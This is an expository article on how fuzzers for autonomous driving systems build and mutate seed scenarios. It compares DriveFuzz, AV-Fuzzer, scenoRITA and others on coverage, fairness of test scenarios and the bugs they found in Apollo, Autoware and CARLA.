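# Construction of seed inputs for fuzzing autonomous driving systems

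## Seeds, fuzzers and simulated driving

Fuzzing is automated software testing in which one program, the fuzzer, feeds altered inputs to another program and checks for failures. Researchers use it on autonomous driving systems (ADS), the software that senses a vehicle's surroundings, plans a path and controls the vehicle. For an ADS, the inputs are simulated traffic scenarios. Each scenario the fuzzer starts from is called a seed, and the full set is the seed corpus. A simple seed might put the car at one end of a street on a virtual map, with a destination at the other end, a parked van in between and light rain.

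In 1988 Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, assigned a class project on fuzzing, in which students fed random input to Unix command-line programs. Between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed. Many later fuzzers start from valid examples, because a program tends to reject pure noise before its more interesting code runs. For example, someone testing an image library supplies working image files, and the fuzzer corrupts them slightly.

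### The fuzzing loop

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing*, carried this method over to driving with a fuzzer they call ASF. Driving fuzzers vary in the details, but the loop goes roughly like this:

1. The fuzzer takes a seed from a queue.
2. It mutates the seed, for example by moving a car a few metres, turning a traffic light red or adding rain.
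3. It executes the result: a simulator plays the scenario while the ADS drives one simulated car, the ego vehicle.
4. An oracle, meaning a rule that decides whether a drive counts as a failure, checks the drive. The fuzzer saves any scenario in which the oracle reports a violation, such as a collision.
5. The fuzzer computes feedback, a measure of how useful the drive was.
6. If the feedback is good, the mutated scenario joins the queue and can serve as the next seed.

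For feedback, ASF divides the driving area into squares one metre across. It keeps a mutated scenario if the ego vehicle crossed a square that no earlier drive had touched. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, chose a measure of bad driving for their fuzzer, DriveFuzz:

$$\text{score} = -\left(ha + hb + ht + os + us + \frac{c}{md}\right)$$

The first five terms count the simulation frames with hard acceleration, hard braking, hard turns, oversteer and understeer. *md* is the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other actor (a car, cyclist or pedestrian), and *c* is an adjustable weight. Passing a pedestrian at half a metre therefore lowers the score by 2*c*, compared with 0.2*c* at five metres. When no mutated scenario in a round causes a violation, DriveFuzz carries the lowest-scoring one into the next round.

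Fuzzers for ordinary software usually use code coverage, the share of the program's code that has run, as feedback, but this works badly for driving. When Kim and colleagues fuzzed Autoware, an open-source ADS, for six hours, code coverage soon levelled off at about 32%. After that, the car still reached new parts of the map and continued to crash and speed. Much of the code that never ran was unrelated to the drive, such as the graphical interface and unused alternative controllers.

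### How a scenario differs from a file

Unlike an image file, a driving scenario is only partly fixed before the test starts, because what happens later depends on what the ADS has already done. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) defines a test case as $(q_0, s_0, \ldots, s_n)$, where $q_0$ is the initial state of the ego vehicle and the $s_i$ are the successive states of the other moving objects. The ADS determines the ego vehicle's later states, $q_1$ to $q_n$, by driving. But some simulated cars brake for the ego vehicle, so their later states also depend on the ADS, and one seed can produce quite different traffic under two different systems. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) defines a test case more simply, as just an initial state and a route.

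Mutation also has to change. A classic fuzzer such as AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) flips bits in a file largely regardless of their meaning. In a scenario file, each field represents an object in the simulated world, so Hu and colleagues replaced bit-flipping with operations that respect the fields. These operations nudge a coordinate, mirror a car's position across the driving area, switch a light, draw a random value from a permitted range, or insert another car along the route.

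AFL can start hundreds of runs per second, but *Dance of the ADS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the average run of one driving scenario at several minutes. At three minutes each, a six-hour session on one simulator allows 120 runs, which leaves little time to move away from a poor seed.

Repeating a run may also give a different result. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, has had deterministic physics in its synchronous mode since version 0.9.12 (corkyw10, *CARLA 0.9.12 Release*, 2021), but the driving system may still vary. Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots for a property they call determinacy, which means that a system that completes a manoeuvre from some state should also complete it when started from any intermediate state along the way. Most of the eight failed on this or on a companion property, that a system which passes a hard test should pass easier ones.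 Testers use a dry run of the ADS on an unmodified seed to check that it completes the mission (the drive from the assigned start to the assigned goal). These failures weaken the evidence from a dry run, because one success doesn't guarantee another. Some tools include dry runs in the fuzzing loop. *FuzzSense* (2025), a modular fuzzing framework, executes the seeds without mutation in the first round or rounds.

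### The driving system and the simulator

A conventional ADS has four modules that run in sequence. Sensing collects data from cameras, lidar, radar and GPS. Perception interprets the data to describe the surroundings, including where other vehicles are and how they are moving. Planning computes a route to the goal and keeps adjusting it for obstacles and traffic rules. Actuation, which some researchers call control, converts the planned path into steering, throttle and brake commands. In an end-to-end system, one learned model replaces the last three modules.

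Kim and colleagues test the whole chain of modules because a fault in one may show up much later in the chain. A perception module that slightly overestimates the distance to an obstacle can look fine when tested alone but lead the planner to drive the car into the obstacle.

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes a driving simulator made up of a server and a client. The server computes the physics and renders the scene. The client sends driving commands and receives sensor readings, and it can also reset the world, change the weather or move the car to a new starting place. In each frame of a fuzzing run, CARLA applies the latest command from the ADS, advances every actor by one step and produces new sensor data, which the ADS uses to choose its next command.

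The first version of CARLA had two towns, with 2.9 km and 1.4 km of drivable road, and 18 combinations of weather and light. CARLA now offers cities, highways and rural roads on a much newer graphics engine, Unreal Engine 5.8. Researchers are slow to adopt new versions, however, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still used version 0.9.15 and six of its stock towns. The other simulator common in this literature is LGSVL, or SVL, which Hu and colleagues connected to Apollo, the ADS of the Chinese company Baidu. Seeds for either simulator are limited by its maps, so a seed can't include a level crossing unless one of the maps has one.

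The usual oracles check for five things: collision, leaving the lane, running a red light, speeding and immobility. The simulator makes most of these easy, since it knows the exact position of everything. Thresholds differ, however. DriveFuzz reports a violation once the ego vehicle has stood still for 60 seconds without a legitimate reason, whereas Wang and colleagues typically wait more than five minutes in their fuzzer, ScenarioFuzz. A car that freezes for two minutes is a failure in one tool and an uneventful drive in the other, so raw counts of violations don't compare well between tools. (Nor do they count bugs. One bug can produce dozens of violations.)

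### What a seed contains

Researchers describe a scenario by sorting its contents into layers. *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer, 2017) uses five: the road itself, traffic infrastructure, temporary changes to either, objects such as vehicles and pedestrians, and the weather. In its worked example of a German motorway, layer 1 contains two lanes and a hard shoulder, and layer 2 contains the painted lines and crash barriers. Layer 3 is empty. Layer 4 contains a blue car starting to change lanes behind a yellow one, and layer 5 specifies normal weather.

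Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, later rearranged the layers for cities. They moved signs, lights and markings into layer 1 and gave layer 2 to roadside structures such as buildings. They kept a sixth layer, for digital information, from earlier work and placed the current colour of a traffic light there. They also sharpened the rule about time, so that nothing in layers 1 to 3 changes during a scenario and anything that does change belongs in a higher layer. For example, a standing tree is in layer 2, a falling tree is in layer 4, and a tree that lies across the road for the whole scenario is in layer 3.

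Hu and colleagues print one complete test case for SVL, which works as a seed. Here are its fields, sorted by the five-layer model:

| Field | Value | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Map | SanFrancisco | 1 and 2, road and infrastructure |
| Driving area | Rectangle of about 124 by 62 metres | 1, road |
| Ego vehicle | Lincoln2017MKZ | 4, actors |
| Mission | Start at x = 153.26, y = 233.64, z = 10.21, plus an end point | Outside the layers |
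| Other vehicles | A sedan and an SUV, each with a position | 4, actors |
| Traffic light | Green, with a position | 2, infrastructure |
| Weather | Sunny | 5, weather |
| Time | 9 am | 5, weather (light) |

The model has no layer for the mission because it covers only what an observer could see, and a destination is an intention. No field covers temporary changes such as roadworks.

ASF, DriveFuzz and the fuzzer by Wang and colleagues all take the road layout from the seed. ASF mutates the vehicles, light, weather and time, but keeps the seed's map, driving area and mission. DriveFuzz generates and mutates actors and slippery patches and mutates the weather, but keeps the seed's map and mission. Wang and colleagues' fuzzer can't reshape roads in CARLA, but it can alter the mission within the stretch of road that the seed marks out.

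### Building, selecting and mutating seeds

People use "seed generation" for several tasks, which makes the literature confusing. Construction produces the corpus before fuzzing begins. For example, someone writes scenarios by hand, or a program picks pairs of points on a map, as DriveFuzz does. Selection chooses which available seed to run next, and mutation alters that seed. ScenarioFuzz does these in separate steps. It builds a corpus from map data, filters the corpus by town, road type and nearby traffic infrastructure, draws a seed at random from what remains, and then changes the weather and traffic.

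*MoDitector* (2025), a fuzzer that targets failures of individual ADS modules, has a component called Adaptive Seed Generation. Its evaluation compared three variants of this component. One replaced the selection rule with random choice, and the other two each removed one level of mutation. Without fine-grained mutation the tool found 41.7 critical scenarios for the module under test, and without coarse-grained mutation it found only 27.3. All three variants change what happens after the fuzzer has its seeds, so the results don't show whether a different starting corpus would have helped.

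### Three senses of validity

A seed may fail before it tests anything. "Valid" has three meanings here, and a seed can pass one check and fail the next.

In the first sense, a seed is valid if it loads and runs in the simulator. A seed with two overlapping cars fails this check in CARLA, which does not spawn a vehicle where another already stands. DriveFuzz prevents overlaps by requiring actors to start at least a few metres apart and drawing a new position for any actor placed too close to another. Minor scripting errors can also shut CARLA down abruptly with no clear diagnosis, according to *CARJAN* (2025), which describes a tool for composing CARLA scenarios.

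The second sense is physical possibility. A scene with a pedestrian moving at 60 km/h may load without errors, but no human runs that fast. Kim and colleagues give 6 mph (about 10 km/h) as an example of a cap for pedestrians, and Wang and colleagues keep them between 1 and 4 metres per second (about 4 to 14 km/h). Software easily produces impossible scenes when it combines parts without checking whether they fit together. Bagschik and colleagues had earlier assembled scenes from database entries, but many were physically impossible or unreasonable, so they turned to explicit rules about which elements can be combined.

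Validity in the third sense means that the ego vehicle has a fair chance to drive safely. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) that can brake at 8 m/s² needs $v^2/2a$, or about 12 metres, to stop, ignoring reaction time. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 8 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the scene is physically possible but no driver could avoid the collision. Li and colleagues call the resulting verdict a false rejection, and argue that even the hardest test must leave the vehicle some feasible manoeuvre.

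This third check is difficult to make. DriveFuzz limits starting positions and top speeds, but Kim and colleagues claim only that these limits rule out most unfair scenarios. The limits are set without computing whether the ego vehicle could still stop when two paths cross. After a collision, ASF uses the record to work out which party was at fault. *AuthSim* (2025), a scenario generator, discourages other cars from deliberately ramming an ego vehicle that is driving normally, and 94.1% of the collisions it produced were meaningful by its developers' own criterion.

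Strict limits can also exclude realistic scenarios. DriveFuzz's example cap of 20 mph for other cars rules out much reckless traffic, but also ordinary highway traffic. A scenario can also be too easy to be informative. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that meets a green light at a distance and speed that let it pass without adjusting, so a careful system and a reckless one would both succeed.

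### What lies within reach of a seed

The seed limits which scenarios a fuzzer can find. If no mutation changes the map, a fuzzer that starts from a straight road can never produce a roundabout. Other dangerous scenarios are reachable in principle but may take more mutations than a budget of a few hundred runs allows.

A six-hour test of Autoware by Wang and colleagues suggests that a fixed starting scene can put a bug out of a fuzzer's reach. They compared their own fuzzer with two earlier ones, AV-Fuzzer and SAMOTA, which they had adapted to their framework. AV-Fuzzer fixes where every vehicle starts and mutates only the manoeuvres of the other cars. It found 60 failing scenarios on a straight road but none at a crossroad, where the manoeuvres available to the other cars never met the ego vehicle's path. Of the 60 failures, 28 were red-light violations, which should count for less because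 Autoware recognised no traffic lights in this set-up. That fault makes the zero more significant, because it was present at the crossroad too. SAMOTA, which could choose among three missions there, recorded 11 red-light violations, but AV-Fuzzer could not expose the fault from its fixed start.

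## AV-Fuzzer and scenoRITA: fixed and freely placed starting traffic

Unlike AV-Fuzzer, which fixes its starting traffic, scenoRITA (Huai, Almanee and colleagues, 2023) lets almost everything about the other traffic change, including where it starts. It reaches far more of the map, but free placement also makes it easy to produce crashes that no driver could have avoided.

### How AV-Fuzzer searches

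*AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested Apollo 3.5 in the LGSVL simulator on two roads, a freeway and an urban street. The user chooses the road and places the ego vehicle and the other cars (two, according to Huai and colleagues) some distance apart, all at rest. The ego vehicle must reach the far end of the road. In each time slice, the other cars can speed up or slow down to a target speed between 0 and 41 m/s, stay in their lane, or change lanes.

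AV-Fuzzer searches with a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidates and breeds new ones from the better ones. Here each candidate is a whole scenario, written as a list of manoeuvres for each car. Mutation replaces one manoeuvre with a random one, with a probability of 0.3. Crossover swaps a car and all its manoeuvres between two scenarios, with a probability of 0.4. The score depends on a quantity called safety potential:

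$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

$d_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance the ego vehicle can travel without hitting anything, and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is the distance it needs to stop with comfortable braking. A car that has 20 metres of clear road and needs 12 to stop has a δ of 8 metres. AV-Fuzzer computes δ four times a second, takes the lowest value in the run, and favours scenarios where that value is small.

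When a scenario comes close to a crash, AV-Fuzzer pauses the main search and spends five generations on variants of it, at twice the usual mutation rate. (The paper calls these near misses "seeds", a narrower use of the word than usual.)

Populations in a genetic algorithm also tend to grow alike, so AV-Fuzzer restarts when the score no longer improves on the average of the last five generations. It draws 1,000 random sets of manoeuvres, projects where each would take the cars, and keeps the sets whose paths differ most from those already tried. This comparison needs no simulation, so it takes little time compared with test runs, which average 3.6 minutes. However, a restart changes only the manoeuvres, and the cars return to the same starting points on the same road.

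### The crashes AV-Fuzzer found

In ten hours on each road, AV-Fuzzer found 13 crashes, 5 on the freeway and 8 on the urban street. A rival method based on reinforcement learning found 5 in the same time, and random manoeuvres found 1. AV-Fuzzer's developers sorted the 13 crashes into five types:

| Type | What the other cars do | What Apollo does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One overtakes, cuts in close and slows down | Fails to anticipate the cut-in and rear-ends it |
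| 2 | Two slow cars speed up while Apollo is overtaking them | Stays on an outdated path between two lanes and hits one |
| 3 | One drifts in slowly from the next lane | Mispredicts its path, or tries to overtake across it |
| 4 | The car ahead hits a stationary car and stops dead | Brakes too late |
| 5 | Two drive side by side | Takes them for a single car in the next lane and accelerates |

Another 90 hours on each road produced 46 more crashes, all variants of the same five types. The developers took this as a sign that the search was saturated. It probably was, but only for two roads with a couple of cars in fixed places. Apollo may well have had other faults that this traffic could not trigger.

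### Traffic that can start anywhere

In scenoRITA, Huai and colleagues changed the genetic algorithm so that each candidate is one obstacle (their word for an actor) and a scenario is a group of 10 to 30 obstacles. An obstacle has nine genes: an identity number, start position, end position, length, width, height, speed, type, and whether it moves. Crossover swaps a stretch of genes between two obstacles in the same scenario, so a new obstacle may combine the start position of one with the end position of the other. Mutation redraws a single gene, or adds or removes an obstacle. The ego vehicle's mission also differs between scenarios.

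Swapping genes like this easily produces unrealistic traffic. If a car and a pedestrian exchange speeds, the pedestrian may end up walking at 50 km/h. ScenoRITA therefore redraws any value outside set limits. The speed limits are 4.5 to 10.5 km/h for pedestrians, 6 to 30 km/h for bicycles and 8 to 110 km/h for vehicles, and similar limits apply to size.

To check an obstacle's start and destination, scenoRITA turns the map into a directed graph whose links follow the direction of traffic. It then searches the graph for a lawful path between the two positions, using the path-finding algorithms that Apollo uses for its own routes. If no such path exists, scenoRITA corrects the positions. Steering and speed controllers then move the obstacle along the shortest path.

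The resulting traffic is lawful in the limited sense that obstacles follow the lanes in the right direction at plausible speeds. Their trajectories are fixed in advance, so they don't brake or give way for the ego vehicle. Huai and colleagues left scenarios focused on traffic lights and stop signs to future work.

### Counting scenoRITA's violations

ScenoRITA's five oracles report collisions, driving more than 8 km/h over the speed limit, spending more than five seconds astride a lane line, accelerating faster than 4 m/s², and braking harder than 4 m/s².

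After a run, scenoRITA removes duplicate violations with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups data points lying close together, and counts each group as one unique violation. For a collision, it compares the ego vehicle's position and speed, the side of the impact, and the obstacle's type, size and speed. This reduced a total of 5,617 violations to 1,146. Engineers have fewer near-identical reports to read, but the step saves no simulation time because the duplicates have already run. Because position is compared, a single fault that appears at two junctions can still count twice.

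The problem affects other fuzzers too. In DoppelTest, the system under test drives every vehicle. Li, Sifakis and colleagues report that only 4 of the 52 accident scenarios it produced were distinct.

Huai and colleagues ran scenoRITA on Apollo 7.0 with four maps of places in California. They did five 12-hour runs per map, and each scenario lasted 30 seconds.

| Map | Lanes | Total lane length | Unique violations | Collisions among them |
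|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borregas Avenue | 60 | 3 km | 305 | 27 |
| San Mateo | 1,305 | 24 km | 255 | 15 |
| San Francisco | 1,524 | 109 km | 431 | 14 |
| Sunnyvale | 3,061 | 107 km | 155 | 6 |

Only 62 of the 1,146 violations were collisions. Unsafe lane changes made up about half (565), followed by hard braking (240), speeding (208) and fast acceleration (71). The smallest map produced the most collisions. Huai and colleagues think this is because obstacles on a large map can start far from the ego vehicle and need many generations to come near it. If so, free placement wastes much of the traffic on large maps.

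Two older fuzzers served as baselines. AV-Fuzzer found 7 unique violations on the San Francisco map, and AutoFuzz, a grammar-based fuzzer, found 37 on Borregas Avenue. These totals flatter scenoRITA, for several reasons:

- AV-Fuzzer searches only for collisions, but the comparison scored it on all five oracles.
- ScenoRITA uses Apollo's lightweight built-in simulation, which tests only the planning module, and it runs scenarios in parallel. It got through about 408 scenarios an hour in San Francisco, compared with 44 for AV-Fuzzer. Per 100 scenarios, that is roughly 1.8 unique violations against 0.26, so a 62-fold lead shrinks to about sevenfold.
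- AutoFuzz could not run for longer than an hour at a time, so it had 5 hours in total against scenoRITA's 60. It actually found more unique violations per hour (7.4 against 5.1), although short runs have an advantage here because new violations get rarer as a run goes on.

Map coverage is better evidence for free placement. In San Francisco, AV-Fuzzer used one straight lane and reached no junctions or traffic signals, while scenoRITA reached all 91 junctions, 177 of the 201 signals and 4 of the 9 stop signs. ScenoRITA's wide range of missions also exposed places where Apollo stopped and never moved again. Huai and colleagues traced this to a map error, which a fuzzer confined to one lane could have found only by luck, and Apollo's developers accepted their fix.

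### The smallest fair starting gap

*DiaVio* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with free placement, in which a test generator gave other vehicles random starting states and had them drive at constant speed. The generator produced 1,109 crashes in 240 hours, but manual diagnosis attributed every one to the other vehicles, and none revealed a bug in the ADS.

A simple calculation can rule out the worst starts. Take the earlier case of an ego vehicle that brakes from 50 km/h at 8 m/s², which Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *DynNPC*, give as Apollo's maximum deceleration. Now put a stationary car in its lane, with no room to swerve, and let the ADS take half a second to detect the car and start braking. The smallest fair gap, measured from bumper to bumper, is then

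$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 13.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 6.9 + 12.1 = 19 \text{ metres}$$

If the fuzzer spawns the stationary car 15 metres ahead instead, the ego vehicle hits it at about 29 km/h, no matter how good its software is.

The smallest fair gap depends heavily on the rest of the scenario. If rain halves the available braking to 4 m/s², it grows to about 31 metres. A seed with a 25-metre gap would then be fair in dry weather but unfair once a mutation adds rain, so a fuzzer has to repeat the check after mutating the weather. If the car ahead is moving at a steady 30 km/h, only the difference in speed matters, and a gap of about 5 metres is enough. If that car can brake as hard as the ego vehicle, the gap has to be about 15 metres.

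The same reasoning applies to a crash that scenoRITA produced in San Francisco. Apollo was driving at 8.33 m/s, 7.07 metres behind an obstacle moving at 3.3 m/s. It wrongly predicted that the obstacle would leave the road, kept its speed and ran into it. Huai and colleagues give the braking needed as 4.92 m/s², but that is roughly the figure for a stationary obstacle. Because this one was moving in the same direction as Apollo, gentle braking of about 1.8 m/s² would have avoided the collision if Apollo had braked at once.

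A real ADS doesn't brake as consistently as the formula assumes. Li, Sifakis and colleagues found that Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 m/s when it began braking at that speed than when it began at 30 m/s. A tester would do better to measure the stopping distance and add a margin. *DynNPC* uses a fixed threshold and lets a car slow down in front of the ego vehicle only if it is at least 30 metres ahead. With the half-second delay and full braking above, 30 metres is enough for the ego vehicle to stop for a stationary car from up to about 66 km/h.

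### Unfair crashes from a fair start

Even with careful starting positions, a test can produce a crash that the ego vehicle can't avoid by braking. AV-Fuzzer starts every vehicle at rest, when the ego vehicle needs no stopping distance, but another car can still cut in later and brake. In AV-Fuzzer's type 4 crash, Apollo was travelling at 41 km/h and began to brake 7.3 metres from a car that had stopped abruptly, but it needed at least 8.75 metres to stop. The developers point out that Apollo might have avoided the crash by steering into the next lane if it was free.

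*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a way to judge such cases by replaying them with a reference model in place of the ADS. The other car's movements stay fixed. The model follows the ego vehicle's recorded path but brakes according to a standard based on UN Regulation 157, the rules for automated lane keeping. If the model avoids the collision, the collision counts as the ADS's fault. Because the model can only brake, the test can't identify crashes that a driver could have avoided by steering.

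### Effectiveness and validity

Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue that many test methods are not both effective and valid. An effective method finds defects quickly, comprehensively and with few resources, and a valid one avoids false rejections and lucky passes. They define *NS* as the scenarios that the vehicle should handle safely in normal operation, and *GS* as the scenarios that a method can generate. They would prefer the two sets to match but would accept *GS* lying inside *NS*, which leaves coverage incomplete but rules out impossible tests. They conclude that most methods generate scenarios that are either too hard to be fair or too easy to reveal much.

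AV-Fuzzer does poorly on both counts. It finds crashes quickly, but on very little road. On validity, the critique cites *DiaVio*, which diagnosed 192 AV-Fuzzer violations by hand and found other vehicles at fault in 151 (78.6%), leaving 41 for Apollo. When Huai and colleagues reran AV-Fuzzer for 12 hours, they blamed Apollo for none of the 190 collisions. In 69 of them another car drove into the back of the ego vehicle, and they attributed the other 121 to reckless lane changes by the other car.

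This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which attributes every crash it reports to Apollo. The rerun used a partly reimplemented AV-Fuzzer and a much newer Apollo, which may explain some of the difference. The rest may come from how the researchers assign blame. ScenoRITA's collision oracle treats the ego vehicle as not at fault whenever the other car is on a lane boundary. That rule would exclude many type 3 crashes, including one in which Apollo predicted a speed of zero for a car moving at 4.56 m/s, which looks like a real perception or prediction fault. So "none" is probably too low, but the *DiaVio* figure still suggests that most of AV-Fuzzer's crashes are weak evidence of faults in Apollo.

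The critique seems to misclassify AV-Fuzzer as a tool whose traffic reacts to the ego vehicle. In AV-Fuzzer's equations, each car's next manoeuvre depends only on that car's state and its previous manoeuvre. This matters because Li, Sifakis and colleagues advise using non-reactive traffic only where the ego vehicle has to give way. In those situations, the test is fair as long as the other cars obey the rules of the road.

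ScenoRITA covers the map much better, but there is less evidence about its validity. The critique lists it as a fuzzer with fixed trajectories but does not report how many of its crashes were unavoidable. Huai and colleagues checked all its collision scenarios by hand. Its hard-braking violations are more doubtful, because the oracle does not account for why the vehicle braked. In the example above, a stationary car between 19 and 31 metres ahead forces the ego vehicle either to crash or to brake harder than 4 m/s². Some of the 240 hard-braking violations may therefore be correct emergency stops.

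Li, Sifakis and colleagues propose calculating the hardest test that is still fair. Take an ego vehicle at distance $x_e$ from a merge, moving at speed $v_e$. Another car approaches the merge from distance $x_a$ at the speed limit $v_l$, and a third car stands still at distance $x_f$ beyond it. The ego vehicle can safely go first if

$$TA(x_e, v_e) \le \frac{x_a}{v_l} \quad \text{and} \quad B(VA(x_e, v_e)) \le x_f$$

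*TA* is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the merge, *VA* is its speed on arrival, and *B* is its braking distance from that speed. The hardest fair test for going first makes both sides equal. In an intersection test of CARLA's autopilot, for example, the ego vehicle started 11.05 metres from the conflict point at 5 m/s. The critical distances were 27.6 metres for the approaching car and 12.6 metres for the stationary one. If either car is closer, the ego vehicle should wait, which is safe if it can stop before the conflict point.

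This lets a tester compute fairness before the run, provided the acceleration and braking functions are known. But the calculation handles only one conflict with one approaching car, whereas a scenoRITA scenario has at least ten obstacles.

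## DriveFuzz: forty empty, sunny roads

DriveFuzz avoids the problem of choosing fair starting traffic by including none in its seeds. Each of its 40 seeds is an empty, sunny road with a start and a goal for the ego vehicle. Mutation later adds cars, pedestrians, slippery patches and bad weather. DriveFuzz accepts a seed only after a dry run in which the ADS drives the empty road without a violation. This precaution is sensible, but it may discard some of the routes most worth testing.

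### Building the seeds

Kim and colleagues build their seeds on the maps supplied with CARLA. They picked five common parts of a road network: urban streets, highways, interchanges, intersections and roundabouts. For each part, an algorithm produces eight seeds as follows:

1. It draws a random waypoint near the chosen road part as the start. (Waypoints are positions on the lanes that the map already defines.)
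2. It draws another waypoint nearby as the goal, and draws both again if they coincide.
3. It leaves the lists of actors and puddles empty and sets the weather to sunny.
4. It loads the scenario in CARLA and lets the ADS drive it. This is the dry run.
5. If the oracles report no violation, the seed joins the corpus. Otherwise the algorithm discards the mission and goes back to step 1.

This takes little expertise or computing time. A run lasts 150 seconds on average, so 40 dry runs would take 100 minutes on one simulator if every mission passed at the first attempt.

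The resulting files are tiny. *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yang, Zhou and Chen) prints one that contains only the name of a CARLA map (Town01) and the coordinates and headings of the start and goal. The goal is about 16 metres from the start in a straight line, but it lies behind the car and faces the opposite way, so the car probably has to drive round the block to reach it.

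The five road parts matter more than the random draw, because they guarantee eight missions at roundabouts and eight at interchanges, however rare these are on the maps. The downloadable version of DriveFuzz may not guarantee this. Yang and colleagues write that the tool draws the start and goal from all available locations on a map and filters them by the distance between them, and they don't mention road parts. Wang and colleagues criticize random missions, and their fuzzer, ScenarioFuzz, takes its missions from the structure of the map.

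### Adding traffic, puddles and weather

DriveFuzz works on one seed at a time, in cycles. Each cycle first adds one actor or puddle to the scenario. DriveFuzz then makes several versions of the scenario by mutating the new component or the weather, and runs each version. If none of them causes a violation, the version with the worst driving score becomes the starting point for the next cycle. After a set number of cycles without a violation, DriveFuzz moves on to the next seed.

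A new actor is a vehicle or a pedestrian. It gets a random starting position within a set range of the ego vehicle, a destination, a target speed and one of four ways of moving:

- **Autopilot:** it drives or walks lawfully, using the simulator's exact knowledge of the traffic.
- **Manoeuvre:** it carries out a list of timed moves, such as driving forward or changing lanes.
- **Linear:** it heads straight for its destination and ignores everything in between.
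- **Immobile:** it stays where it is.

Later mutations can change anything about the actor except its type and its way of moving. Puddles are invisible patches with less grip, like black ice, and DriveFuzz varies their location, size and friction. The eight weather parameters are rain, cloud, wind, fog, wetness, standing water, and the direction and height of the sun. Kim and colleagues list the weather as affecting only sensing and perception, so in their scheme a rainstorm makes it harder to see, but only puddles lengthen the stopping distance.

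Testers can also restrict what DriveFuzz adds. One strategy adds only nearby actors that perform manoeuvres, such as cutting in. Another fills the road with lawful traffic, a third adds an actor that is immobile or moves in a straight line, and a fourth adds only puddles.

Building up a scene from an empty road takes time. If each cycle tests four versions, DriveFuzz adds its tenth component only after 36 runs, or an hour and a half on one simulator. ScenoRITA has at least ten obstacles on the road from the first run. But someone who examines a DriveFuzz failure can see which addition came just before it.

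### Keeping the mutants physically possible

DriveFuzz starts a test only after CARLA has loaded everything, so no car or puddle can appear suddenly in front of the ego vehicle. It also applies the limits on starting positions and top speeds mentioned earlier.

The conference slides for *DriveFuzz* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022) give five metres as an example of the required gap between actors. Actors must also stay clear of buildings, traffic lights and other fixed objects. Finding a position that meets these conditions took an average of 300 retries, and 2,000 in an extreme case. The retries need no simulation and take little time. DriveFuzz's own modules together used 6% of the fuzzing time, or about 9 seconds of an average run.

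The example speed cap of 20 mph, which rules out ordinary highway traffic, sits oddly with the eight seeds on highways.

As Kim and colleagues argue, these limits and the four ways of moving rule out a pedestrian who waits at the kerb and jumps out at the last moment. But a pedestrian who walks in a straight line does not stop for cars, and may enter the lane 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, which needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h, as calculated earlier. A careful driver might have slowed down on seeing the pedestrian approach, so somebody still has to look at the recording to decide whether the test was fair.

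### One seed, from empty road to collision

The slides by Kim and colleagues show how one seed leads to a crash. The seed consists of a map, a start and a destination. In the first round, DriveFuzz runs four mutated versions, none of which causes a violation. Three score 100 and the fourth scores 88, so DriveFuzz selects the fourth. (The slides appear to count down from 100, whereas the formula given earlier starts from zero.) In the second round, DriveFuzz mutates the selected scenario further until a collision occurs, then saves the vehicle's states and reports the failure. The slides show seven mutated versions in all, which would take about 17 minutes at DriveFuzz's average speed.

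The 12 lost points could come from, say, 12 frames in which the car brakes harder than 0.6 g (about 5.9 m/s²). ScenoRITA reports braking above 4 m/s² as a violation, whereas DriveFuzz treats hard braking only as a hint that the scenario is worth pursuing.

The same kind of search exposed a bug in Behavior Agent, a simple driving system that comes with CARLA. DriveFuzz placed puddles where they lowered the driving score most by causing oversteer and hard acceleration. In a puddle, the wheels spin without speeding up the car, so the controller applies more and more torque. When the car regains its grip on dry road, it lurches forward and goes out of control, even with no other vehicle nearby.

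The slides also list a failure to perceive the puddle among the faults behind this crash, which seems unfair because DriveFuzz's puddles are invisible. The stronger complaint is that Behavior Agent lacks electronic stability control, the standard safety feature that brakes individual wheels and limits engine power when a car skids.

Other crashes depend on an actor's exact position. When Autoware turns at an intersection, it can hit a stationary car that partly blocks the way. Kim and colleagues moved the car and found that the collision happened only when the car was between 14.6 and 15.26 metres from the ego vehicle's starting position, a range of 66 centimetres. The corner of the ego vehicle's bumper hits the car because Autoware measures the distance to the obstacle from the centre of the ego vehicle and its planner ignores the vehicle's width.

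### Thirty-four bugs in a week

In a week of fuzzing, DriveFuzz found 34 bugs, 33 of them new. Autoware had 18 (including the known one), Behavior Agent 13 and CARLA 3. By publication, developers had confirmed eight of the Autoware bugs and two of the CARLA bugs. Kim and colleagues ran four simulators in parallel, which comes to about 16,000 runs, or 400 per seed, if all four ran without a break.

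Kim and colleagues replayed the recorded failures and traced each one to a cause by hand, so these figures count bugs and not violations. They also worked out how an attacker could trigger each of the 30 new bugs in the two driving systems, and their answers show how much depended on the seed:

| What triggers the bug | Number of bugs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A particular road, sign or mission | 17 | Steep downhill, underpass, sharp right turn |
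| Another vehicle, a pedestrian or an object | 11 | Car cutting in, stationary car at an intersection |
| A puddle where the vehicle turns | 2 | Loss of control after slipping |

More than half of the bugs can therefore occur without anything DriveFuzz adds to a seed. All 17 also appear under every mutation strategy, which is consistent with this interpretation.

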